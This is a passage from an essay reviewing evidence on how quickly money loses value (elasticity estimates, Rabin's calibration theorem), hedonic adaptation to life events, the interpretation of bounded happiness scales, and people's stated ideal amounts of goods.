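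The table applies the formula to published values of η. The risk and asset-price figures come from *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* (2018), and the saving figure from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that draws on a review of 2,735 estimates. The value of 1.61 is Acland and Greenberg's average, mentioned in the first section.

| η | Basis | Value at 10 times ordinary income | Value at 1,000 times | Ceiling |
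|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Individual risk-taking, low end | 3.32 | 23.14 | None |
| 1 | Logarithmic curve | 2.30 | 6.91 | None |
| 1.26 | Happiness surveys | 1.73 | 3.21 | 3.85 |
| 1.61 | Average across methods | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| 1.7 | Saving, United States | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 2 | Individual risk-taking, high end | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Asset prices | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Modest differences in η greatly change how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1.26, a person with ten times the ordinary income has less than half of the gain that any amount of extra money could bring. If η is 1.61, that person has three-quarters of it. If η is 10, just doubling an ordinary income brings 99.8% of the possible gain, which is hard to believe of anyone.

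The confidence intervals for both the happiness estimate and the average across methods exclude 1. Acland and Greenberg's interval runs from 1.18 to 2.05. But these intervals apply only to the incomes studied. If η drops below 1 at some higher income and stays there, the value of money has no upper limit, whatever η is at lower incomes.

There is some evidence that η falls with income. Studies of saving estimate how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. In the standard model, this responsiveness equals 1/η, because people whose marginal utility falls quickly want to keep their spending steady. The review that *GATE* uses puts it at 0.594 in the United States and finds that it is higher in richer countries, by about 0.13 for each doubling of income per person. If that trend continued, η would fall below 1 at roughly nine times the US income level. That extrapolation is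 too long to trust much, but assuming that η stays constant at unlimited wealth requires an even longer one.

Equitable Growth (2025), a US research organization, says that academics know little about marginal utility outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, adjusted for household size. About 85% of US households are within that range. Hammitt (2026) argues more broadly that every method of estimating marginal utility depends on strong assumptions, so anyone who uses these estimates to weigh one person's gains against another's has to rely on judgement.

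### What people's gambles imply

Gambles should reveal the curve directly, because the faster money loses value for someone, the less a big win matters to them compared with an equally big loss. Suppose a person has an even chance of an income of $50,000 or $100,000. A guaranteed income of $70,700 would be just as good if their η is 1, $66,700 if it is 2, and only $54,000 if it is 10.

Gambles give the least consistent estimates. Layard and colleagues cite values from about 0, for contestants on game shows, to more than 10, for people buying insurance. The standard model can explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets only with a value of 30 or more. *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* offers one reason the high figures may be misleading. If changing their spending is costly, people will invest as though they were more averse to risk than they are.

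In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested whether caution depends on the size of the stakes. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch to the riskier one. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90.

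At the original stakes, people chose the safer lottery a little over five times on average. Larger hypothetical prizes made almost no difference. With real prizes, the average rose to six at 20 times the original stakes and to just over seven at 90 times. If people considered only the prizes, not their existing wealth, five safe choices imply an η between 0.15 and 0.41, and seven imply one between 0.68 and 0.97. So η seemed to rise with the amount at stake, which doesn't fit a curve with a constant η.

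Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected in a 2005 comment that everyone in Holt and Laury's experiment had played for low stakes before high ones. In their own experiment, playing the low-stakes version first made people more cautious in the high-stakes one. Larger stakes still increased caution, but by less than Holt and Laury had reported. Holt and Laury replied with new data in which each person played at only one scale. Caution again rose with real stakes but not with hypothetical ones. The evidence that larger real stakes make people more cautious therefore seems solid, but the size of the effect at the highest stakes is uncertain because fewer than 20 people played at each of the two highest scales.

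Holt and Laury also fitted a curve to their original results, and it shows what can go wrong outside the data. Its formula is

u(x) = (1 − exp(−0.029 x^0.731))/0.029

where x is the prize in dollars. The formula has a ceiling, and a prize of $77 is already worth half of it. Anyone who followed the curve would therefore prefer a guaranteed $77 to a coin toss between nothing and a billion dollars. The largest prize in the experiment was $346.50. The curve fits choices up to that amount well, but nobody should use it to advise a person about a billion dollars.

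### Rabin's calibration theorem

Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this kind of absurdity does not depend on a particular formula. Suppose a person maximizes the expected utility of their wealth, and their marginal utility never rises as they get richer. If they would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, no matter how large the prize is.

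A rougher version of the argument takes only a few steps. Let w be the person's wealth and u′ their marginal utility. Turning down the bet means that the $110 above w adds no more utility than the $100 below it. Each of the upper dollars is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the lower ones at most u′(w − 100), so

110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

The two points are $210 apart, so marginal utility must fall by at least one-eleventh for every $210 of extra wealth. These declines compound, so a person who is $2,100 richer values an extra dollar at most 39% as much as before, and for someone $21,000 richer the figure is less than a hundredth of 1%. A prize of any size is therefore worth no more to the person than $2,310 would be if every dollar kept its current value. Marginal utility also compounds upward as wealth falls, so losing $1,680 takes away more utility than any prize could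 add. The person must therefore refuse to risk $1,680 for any prize. Rabin's more careful calculation reduces that amount to $1,000.

Many people would turn down the small bet, but almost nobody would turn down a coin toss that could cost them $1,000 or win them a fortune, so something in the assumptions must be wrong. For a person with $300,000, turning down the small bet would also require an η of about 270, far above any estimate in the table.

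The problem may be the assumption that people would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano argued in *Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility* (2006) that we should doubt this assumption before we doubt the theory, because it requires such implausible values of η. Rabin had partly anticipated this objection with an example that assumes refusal only below a certain level of wealth. If a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, the theory implies that at $340,000 they would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

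The more common reply, which Rabin himself favoured, is that people don't evaluate small bets by their final wealth. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people consider gains and losses separately from what they already own, and losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor the two later estimated at about 2.25. Someone with that weighting turns down the bet of $100 against $110, because losing $100 weighs as much as gaining $225. If value is otherwise proportional to the amount, they will still risk $1,000 for any gain above $2,250. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out in 2006 that expected utility theory can also avoid Rabin's result if utility depends on the income from a bet rather than total wealth.

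These replies explain the refusals, but they also make small bets nearly useless for measuring how quickly money loses value over a lifetime. If someone turns down a bet to win $110 or lose $100 because losses hurt, we learn almost nothing from the choice about what a second million would be worth to them. The estimates that don't rely on small bets or asset prices run from about 0.7 to 2, a range that includes the dividing line between the value of money having a ceiling and having none.

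## Do people get used to better and worse circumstances?

Emotional responses to lasting circumstances often fade, a process called hedonic adaptation. A pay rise may feel wonderful in the first month and ordinary three years later. The curves in the previous sections cannot describe both responses, because each curve gives an income a single value, no matter how long a person has had it.

### The hedonic treadmill

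In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people judge their circumstances against a reference level, roughly what they are used to. Circumstances above that level feel good and those below it feel bad. When circumstances change, the reference level moves toward them until they feel neutral. If so, people can stay happy only if their circumstances keep improving, which Brickman and Campbell compared to running on a treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote one of their conclusions, that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". Such a person would have a low reference level, and most of adult life would exceed it.

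Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the idea into equations in 1999. A simplified version is

uₜ = xₜ − rₜ

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + a(xₜ − rₜ)

where x is a person's circumstances, r is the reference level, u is how the person feels, and t counts years. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the reference level closes each year. If a is 0, the reference level never moves. If a is anything higher, it eventually catches up completely.

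To allow for partial adaptation, we can add a number k, the share of an improvement that people eventually get used to. If x counts from where the person started, the second equation becomes

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + a(kxₜ − rₜ)

The table shows how a permanent improvement of 10 units feels over time when a is 0.5.

| Years since the improvement | No adaptation (k = 0) | Partial (k = 0.6) | Complete (k = 1) |
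|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

All three people feel the same on the day of the improvement, so asking them then would reveal nothing about k. A person who adapts completely needs a further improvement of 5 units every year to keep feeling +10. Someone who has fully adapted to the improvement and then loses it feels −10 in the same circumstances that felt neutral before.

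### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is the 1978 study of Illinois lottery winners that Brickman wrote with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. The winners were not clearly happier than the controls. The study also included 29 people paralyzed in accidents, who were less happy than both other groups but still averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Many readers concluded from these results that people adapt to almost anything.

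The results don't support that. The accident victims were much less happy than the controls, by 0.75 standard deviations. The study included too few winners to rule out a large benefit from winning. Nobody had measured either group's happiness before the win or the accident, so the study could not show whether it had fallen, risen or returned to its earlier level.

### Following people through life events

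A better test measures the same people before and after an event. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has asked people about their life satisfaction every year since 1984. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight events, including marriage, bereavement, unemployment and retirement. The effects differed greatly between events, and whether people think of an event as good or bad did not fully explain the differences.

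According to Luhmann and Intelisano, people on average adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years, and more slowly to the death of a spouse. The effects of unemployment and disability last longer. But each of these findings depends on what researchers compare people with.

Marriage appears to have a lasting effect on life satisfaction, even though satisfaction rises around the wedding and then returns to its earlier level. That return can look like complete adaptation, but Stevie Yap and colleagues found that satisfaction declined over the same years in a matched group of people who had not married. Marriage had apparently kept people above the level they would otherwise have fallen to. In *Testing set-point theory in a Swiss national sample* (2014), Ivana Anusic, Yap and Richard Lucas similarly found that the effects of marriage and disability were relatively long-lasting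 after they allowed for normal changes with age.

The choice of starting point also matters. Many Germans live together for years before they marry, so their satisfaction "before marriage" already includes the benefit of having a partner. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a 2026 review by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack (SWB is subjective well-being), instead compares people by whether they have a partner. In the German panel, people who had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.27 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. Those who were single in 2008 but had a partner in 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.30, and those who were single in all three years averaged 6.70. The benefit of a partner shows no sign of wearing off in this comparison, although people who find partners may have been more satisfied to begin with.

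The main evidence on disability is a 2007 study by Lucas, which used German and British panel data. Life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount after people became disabled and hardly recovered. Schimmack points out that many of these people were old and that their health may have kept getting worse, so they may have had no stable condition to adapt to. In another study, people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who had acquired one, even those who had acquired it decades earlier. This suggests that time alone is not enough for people to adapt fully.

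The evidence on unemployment has changed the most. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that satisfaction did not fully recover even after people found new jobs. According to the Replication Index review, better-controlled studies did not confirm this lasting damage. Satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job.

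*Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) used data on 40,121 Germans and modelled several events together, since one event often leads to another. One of the researchers told PsyPost (*Happiness and life events*) that the effect of unemployment was "relatively small and transient", but larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when jobs were scarcer. The death of a partner or child lowered life satisfaction most.

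Some of this disagreement may come from what counts as adaptation. People who recover because they find work have not adapted to unemployment, since their circumstances have improved. An average across everyone who once lost a job mixes them with people who are still unemployed. People also don't seem to get used to repeated unemployment. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that life satisfaction was generally lower with each further spell.

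Most of these studies measured life evaluation rather than feelings. Buecker et al. (2023) note that life events tend to affect life evaluation for longer than they affect feelings. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes et al.) found no immediate effect of becoming unemployed on everyday feelings. A person's judgement of their life may therefore stay low even when their mood has changed little.

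Averages also hide large differences between people. In long-running panels, most people's life satisfaction is fairly stable, but about 20% experience large and lasting changes. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) concluded that the original theory needed five revisions: people's usual level of happiness is not neutral, it differs from person to person, it can change, different parts of well-being can move in different directions, and some people adapt to an event while others don't.

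### Fading emotion or rising aspirations?

A benefit can fade in two ways. Emotions respond strongly to change, so the thrill of a new home weakens once it is no longer new. People can also raise their standards, so that a home they once dreamed of becomes the least they will accept. The Replication Index review treats these as separate processes.

People can get used to an improvement because their emotional response weakens or because their reference level, the level that feels neutral, rises. These two changes can produce the same feeling today but very different feelings after a loss. Suppose an improvement that first felt like +10 now feels like +2. If the person's emotional response has weakened to a fifth of its original strength, losing the improvement takes them back to 0. If their response is as strong as ever but their reference level has risen by 8, losing it takes them to −8.

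Schimmack expects rising aspirations to matter most for income, because people compare incomes, and fading emotion to matter most for housing. He expects neither to matter much for close relationships. His view is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In the German panel, people's satisfaction with their home fell in the years before they moved. This fits rising aspirations better than fading emotion, because fading emotion should return people to neutral, not make them dissatisfied. After the move, satisfaction with housing stayed above its earlier level for at least five years, while life satisfaction hardly changed.

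Another of his examples is less convincing. People who moved from two bedrooms to three had a smaller rise in housing satisfaction than people who moved from one to three. He attributes the difference to aspirations, but the first group also gained only one bedroom, while the second gained two.

Evidence on income is also mixed. A German panel study found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years, but the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years after the draw. The lottery is the better evidence because it isolates the effect of the money.

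### A randomized trial of new houses

Some psychologists have suggested that people do not adapt when an improvement meets a basic need. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) tested this in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, where many families lived in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic with dirt floors. The charity TECHO held lotteries for simple prefabricated houses, which had a raised floor and a sound roof but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. Each house cost less than $1,000, and the family paid a tenth of the cost.

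The study covered 2,373 households in 74 settlements. TECHO could not build everywhere at once, so by the follow-up survey some families had lived in their new houses for about 24 months and others for about 16. The table shows the share of people who were satisfied or very satisfied.

| Satisfied with | Not offered a house | Offered one, about 16 months on | Offered one, about 24 months on |
|---|---|---|---|
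| Quality of life | 53% | 73% | 61% |
| Floor | 37% | 57% | 52% |
| Walls | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Roof | 32% | 61% | 49% |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 54% | 42% |

The gain in satisfaction with quality of life was 60% smaller in the group that had waited longer. The houses had not noticeably deteriorated and the families' incomes had not fallen, so the most likely explanation is that these poor families had got used to better shelter, at least in part.

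The gain in housing satisfaction only partly lasted, although the Replication Index review describes it as lasting. The gains for walls, roof and rain protection were 41% to 55% smaller in the later group, though still large. Only satisfaction with the floor showed no clear decline. Interviewers asked about the walls and roof directly, so the smaller gains there also limit Schimmack's explanation that the quality-of-life gain faded because people stop thinking about their house when they rate their lives.

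The houses were assigned at random, but the length of time people had lived in them by the survey was not. The comparison of 16 and 24 months is across different settlements, which had similar levels of satisfaction before building began. The 12-point difference in the quality-of-life gain is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points.

The published version, *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018), forecasts that the whole effect will have disappeared after 28 months. This forecast comes from a model of adaptation, and nobody observed the disappearance. Other ways of extending the results give different answers. A straight line through the gains at 16 and 24 months reaches zero at about 29 months. If the gain instead shrinks by the same proportion every month, a quarter of the 16-month gain remains at 28 months.

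Aspirations also changed. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, in *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, found that families without a new house were at first more eager to upgrade their homes than families who had one. Eight months later this difference had disappeared, and the families without a new house had not invested any more in their homes. So seeing neighbours do better does not always raise people's standards permanently.

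### Wanting without liking

The treadmill model is one explanation for why people often keep pursuing things that no longer make them happier. In this model, a person who has fully adapted to a high salary gets no pleasure from it but would still suffer if they lost it, so they have good reason to keep working for it.

Another explanation comes from neuroscience. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. They argue that the two depend on partly separate brain systems, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with pleasure, mainly drives wanting.

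Their early evidence came from rats. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine connections in the part of the brain that controls motivation. The rats stopped eating and needed tube feeding to stay alive. Yet when the researchers put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the animals licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they still gaped at bitter tastes. They seemed to like sugar as much as ever but no longer tried to get food.

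Wanting can also increase without an increase in pleasure. Susana Peciña and colleagues reported in 2003 that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. Robinson and Berridge had proposed a similar account of addiction in 1993, in which repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so craving can grow even as the pleasure stays the same or declines.

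It is less clear how well the distinction between desire and pleasure applies to people. Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, since rats can't describe how they feel. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people drugs that raised or blocked dopamine before they listened to music. People enjoyed the music more with the drug that raised dopamine and less with the one that blocked it, which suggests that dopamine can affect human pleasure as well as desire.

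Ordinary ambitions are also very different from cravings for drugs and sugar. In the survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, people mostly chose what they expected to make them happier. Their expectations could be wrong, but that is different from craving something they know gives them no pleasure. Cases of wanting without liking show that strong demand for something is not proof that people enjoy it, but they do not show how often wanting and liking differ in everyday life.

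### A curve that moves

Because people adapt, the steepness of a preference curve depends on how long after a change researchers ask. Layard and De Neve's benchmark of 0.3 points of well-being per unit of log income implies that doubling income adds about 0.21 points. If people eventually get used to 60% of the immediate gain, an immediate gain of 0.21 points would shrink to about 0.08, and a lasting gain of 0.21 points would have started at about 0.52. Surveys of income and happiness probably come closer to measuring the lasting effect, because most respondents have not recently had a large change in income.

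In Frederick and Loewenstein's full model, people respond strongly to small departures from the reference level and less to each additional unit of change. The steep part of the curve also moves up as the reference level rises. An income that seems like more than enough to someone on $50,000 may therefore seem modest once they have spent ten years on $300,000. This could be one reason Jebb and colleagues found higher satiation points in many richer regions. It also means that a plateau among people used to one level of income may not show where they would stop gaining if they got used to another.

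Even a complete record of how people feel would leave open which moment should count. People without disabilities consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are, so someone asked in advance about life with a disability is likely to rate it lower than people who live with one. The advance rating reflects what people would choose to avoid, while the rating from experience reflects how life goes for those who could not avoid it. For outcomes nobody has experienced yet, only advance ratings exist.

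## Can happiness scales show what happens near their ends?

Most of the evidence on income and happiness comes from people's answers on scales with a fixed top and bottom, such as 0 to 10. People may not convert strong feelings into numbers the same way they convert weak ones. If they don't, the curve of answers has a different shape from the curve of feelings, and a plateau in the answers doesn't necessarily mean that happiness has stopped rising with income.

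### From feeling to answer

Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, gave the name "reporting function" to the rule that turns a feeling into an answer. Let h(y) be the happiness a person feels at income y, and let r be the reporting function. The answer R is then

R(y) = r(h(y))

If happier people always give higher answers, a rise in answers means a rise in feelings. The bend of the curve is harder to interpret. Its second derivative, which is negative when a curve flattens as it rises, is

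R″ = r″(h′)² + r′h″

Answers can therefore flatten because feelings do (h″ is negative) or because people squeeze strong feelings into the top of the scale (r″ is negative), and we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

Suppose that each doubling of income adds one unit of feeling, and that a person reports feelings accurately up to 7 but is reluctant to give answers near 10. The first unit of feeling above 7 raises their answer by half a point, and each further unit raises it half as much as the one before.

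| Income | Feeling | Answer | Rise in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 5 | 5 | |
| $50,000 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| $400,000 | 9 | 7.75 | 0.25 |
| $800,000 | 10 | 7.88 | 0.13 |

A survey with few rich respondents would probably find that happiness levels off around $200,000. If the scale allowed only whole numbers, the person would answer 8 at all three of the highest incomes, and the plateau would look perfectly flat. Nobody here has reached the top of the scale, unlike in the 2010 Gallup data.

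### How a ranking can flip

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) that average scores may not even show which of two groups is happier. Suppose everyone in group A answers 7, while half of group B answer 5 and half answer 8. Group A has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 is as large an increase in happiness as three ordinary steps, each 8 should count as 10. That raises group B's average to 7.5, making it the happier group.

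Bond and Lang worked out which data would rule out such a reversal without any assumption about how feelings are distributed. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can have chosen the lowest and nobody in the other group can have chosen the highest. Real data almost never meet this condition, and even meeting it would not always be enough.

Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose the two curves have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. We can stretch the top of the scale by replacing every value h with exp(ch), where a larger c means more stretching. A group's mean then becomes

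exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

This depends on the group's spread as well as its original mean. If group 2 is less happy but more spread out, it overtakes group 1 once c exceeds

2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)

If group 2 is less spread out, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. The ranking is certain to hold only if the spreads are exactly equal.

In an empirical appendix (2018), Bond and Lang used such transformations to reverse nine well-known findings. Nigeria came first among 59 countries when they stretched the top of the scale and last when they stretched the bottom. Each stretch made happiness in the average country as skewed as wealth in the United States. The relative harm of unemployment and inflation also changed. Under the bell curve, one percentage point of unemployment lowered happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. A modest stretch of the top made the two equally harmful,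 and a much larger one made unemployment appear to raise happiness.

Without further evidence about how people use scales, these results show only that happiness could be as skewed as wealth, not that it is. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that it is more useful to ask how close to equal the steps on a scale are than whether they are equal.

### How equal are the steps?

Nobody can check people's happiness ratings against a direct measurement of happiness, but height allows a similar test. Oswald asked 219 students to mark how tall they felt for their sex on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them. He found no clear bend in the relationship between felt and measured height when he looked at men and women separately. This is encouraging, but people may report their height differently from their happiness, and a sample of this size includes few very tall or very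 short people.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) looked instead at what people did after giving their answers, using about 700,000 observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. People who were less satisfied with their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the step from 6 to 7 represented a much smaller change in feeling than the step from 2 to 3, we might expect it to make less difference to what people do.

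That inference assumes that the chance of leaving is proportional to feeling. If people put up with mild dissatisfaction and leave only when miserable, a straight line could result from two curves that cancel out, one in how feeling affects leaving and one in how people turn feelings into ratings. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks (*Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*) that the pattern might not hold in low- and middle-income countries.

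The most direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), which they updated in 2026 with a new survey of 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders for the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest an answer.

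Kaiser and Lepinteur summarized each person's spacing with an index that is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was 0.17. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this departure from equal steps mild, but the steps could still be substantially uneven at one end of the scale. If the step from 9 to 10 represented three times as large a change in feeling as every other step, the index would also be 0.17. The index measures how uneven the steps are, not which ones are larger, and Kaiser and Lepinteur could not determine the exact shape of the reporting function.

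They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some change of scale. With changes no larger than the survey suggests, the figure fell to 25%, and almost none of the reversible estimates had been statistically significant. This is a strong reply to Bond and Lang's concern about the direction of effects. Bond and Lang also worried that people who give the same answer may feel differently, but Kaiser and Lepinteur got nearly identical results when people could answer with any value, not just whole numbers.

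The link between income and life evaluation is particularly secure. In Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, people with higher incomes were more likely to be above any given rung of the ladder, so changing the distances between rungs could not reverse the link.

Comparisons of size are less secure. If the steps on the scale are equal, the same data imply that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are uneven in plausible ways, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Dividing one effect by another cancels out the slope of the reporting function only if both effects are at the same point on the scale. Oswald had expected this cancellation to make such trade-offs safe, but a regression combines people at many points, and unemployment may matter most at points where income matters less.

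### One person's 7 and another's 8

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone uses the same reporting function. If richer people have stricter standards, they may answer 7 when a poorer person with the same feeling would answer 8. On Layard and De Neve's benchmark, a rise in standards of only 0.21 points would hide the whole gain from doubling income.

Wherever the data had at least four possible answers, Bond and Lang tested whether groups use the same reporting function. They rejected that hypothesis every time, including for different age groups and for different years in the same country. But the test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so a rejection could also mean this assumption is wrong.

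Kaiser and Lepinteur found that personal characteristics such as education explained less than 6% of the differences in how people spaced the numbers. That makes it less likely that richer people space them very differently. It doesn't show that a 7 means the same to everyone, because two people can use equal steps but start from different standards.

Randomized studies avoid part of this problem. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that regressions can reveal average effects on happiness even when people use scales differently, although they can't rank groups by average happiness. In a lottery, for example, winners and non-winners should include the same mix of strict and generous raters. The comparison becomes unreliable if winning changes how people use the scale.

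### When the scale stretches

People may also change how they use a scale over time, which researchers call rescaling. The top of a life-satisfaction ladder usually stands for "the best possible life for you". As living standards rise, people can imagine a better life than before, so they may give the same feeling a lower number.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe this with a simple formula:

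answer = (h − k)/d

Here h is the feeling measured on the original scale, k is how far the scale has shifted upward, and d is how much it has stretched. A feeling once rated 8 is rated about 7.3 if the scale stretches by 10%, and 6 if it shifts up by two points.

In surveys, rescaling looks exactly like adaptation. Suppose a pay rise lifts someone's answer from 6 to 7, and a few years later they answer 6 again. Their feeling may have returned to 6, or they may still feel 7 but now call that feeling a 6. If they then lost the extra money, they would answer 5 in either case, though they would feel 5 if they had adapted and 6 if they had rescaled. The panel studies of adaptation therefore can't show how much of the fading is in people's feelings and how much is in their use of the scale.

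Prati and Senik tried to measure rescaling from people's memories. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, an apparent gain of 0.23. But when people in 1964 rated how their lives had been five years earlier, the average was only 5.92. The gain was therefore 0.89 when both ratings were made on the 1964 scale.

Americans' reported satisfaction showed no clear long-term trend up to 2008. When this calculation is repeated up to that year, the reconstructed series roughly doubles if the scale shifted and rises about two and a half times if it stretched. The correction can also lower the trend. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, during the war, as in 2018, but the reconstructed level fell by about two points.

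These estimates depend heavily on memory. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik used data on more than 60,000 adults and interpreted the same kind of gap as a bias in how people remember happiness. To measure this bias separately, they asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall how they had felt. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low. Prati and Senik assume that the bias is just as small after five years.

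The reconstructed improvement depends heavily on that assumption. In the American surveys, people rated their present lives 0.74 points higher on average than their lives five years before. If memory alone lowered the older rating by that much, the improvement would disappear. Prati and Senik still found an increase when they assumed a bias of 0.6. As evidence that the bias is constant, they report that people misremembered their income by about the same amount after two years as after one. But memories of income may not behave like memories of happiness, and the income evidence covers only two years, while the surveys asked about five.

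Prati and Senik's index also matches people's sense of whether life has improved over the past year better than changes in their ordinary answers do. But the index and that sense both depend on memory, which partly explains the match. Their results make rescaling a serious alternative to adaptation, though whether American well-being doubled remains very uncertain.

### Which findings survive

The conclusion that each extra dollar adds less happiness is much more secure than Oswald's argument might suggest. Each dollar would add the same amount of feeling only if each doubling of income added twice as much as the one before. It takes nearly five doublings to raise an answer by a full point, so each step on the scale would have to represent about 28 times as much feeling as the step below. People's slider positions were far less uneven than that.

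How quickly extra money loses value as people get richer is less certain, especially near the ends of the scale. If each step contains g times as much feeling as the one below, the true η is lower than the survey estimate by about 0.3 × ln g. If each step is 20% larger than the last, which also gives an index of 0.17, an estimate of 1.26 falls only to about 1.21. But if the step from 9 to 10 is three times as large as the others, η for people around 9 would be about 0.93. That is below the dividing line of 1, so the same survey answers could fit a value of money with no upper limit.

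The income at which a plateau starts is also uncertain, because researchers place it where further gains become too small to detect. If people use the top few scores for a wide range of strong feelings, gains become undetectable at a lower income than they otherwise would. Comparisons between countries are riskier still, since a plateau that starts at a higher income in one country could reflect a different way of using the scale.

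The flattening that Killingsworth and colleagues found among unhappy people is less likely to be an artifact of how people use the scale. If everyone translates feelings into answers in the same way, the person at the 15th percentile of feelings is also at the 15th percentile of answers. At that percentile, reported happiness rose by less than four points out of 100 between an income of $15,000 and the bend at $100,000. If feelings actually kept rising steadily with income, people could produce that bend only by starting to compress their answers very abruptly within those few points. A difference in slope between unhappy and happy people is less certain, because it compares distant parts of the scale.

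At extreme enough incomes, people would reach the top of a bounded happiness scale. If answers rise by 0.3 points per unit of log income, someone who answers 7 would reach 10 at about 22,000 times their current income. Beyond that, their answers could not rise even if they became happier.

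## Do people want as much as possible of a good thing?

The surveys in the previous sections asked people to rate the lives they already had. Researchers can also look for the top of a preference curve directly, by asking people how much of something they would choose if they could have any amount. Most people choose less than the maximum, which we wouldn't expect if more were always better.

### Ideal amounts of seven good things

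In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27. (The abstract gives 6,239 for the second survey, but the final sample was smaller.) Participants chose their ideal levels of health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On average they wanted about 70% to 80% of the maximum. In the first survey, more than a third chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose 100 for happiness.

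When asked for their ideal intelligence and lifespan, people could write in any number. The median ideal IQ was about 130, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years if people aged normally and 120 if a pill gave them eternal youth.

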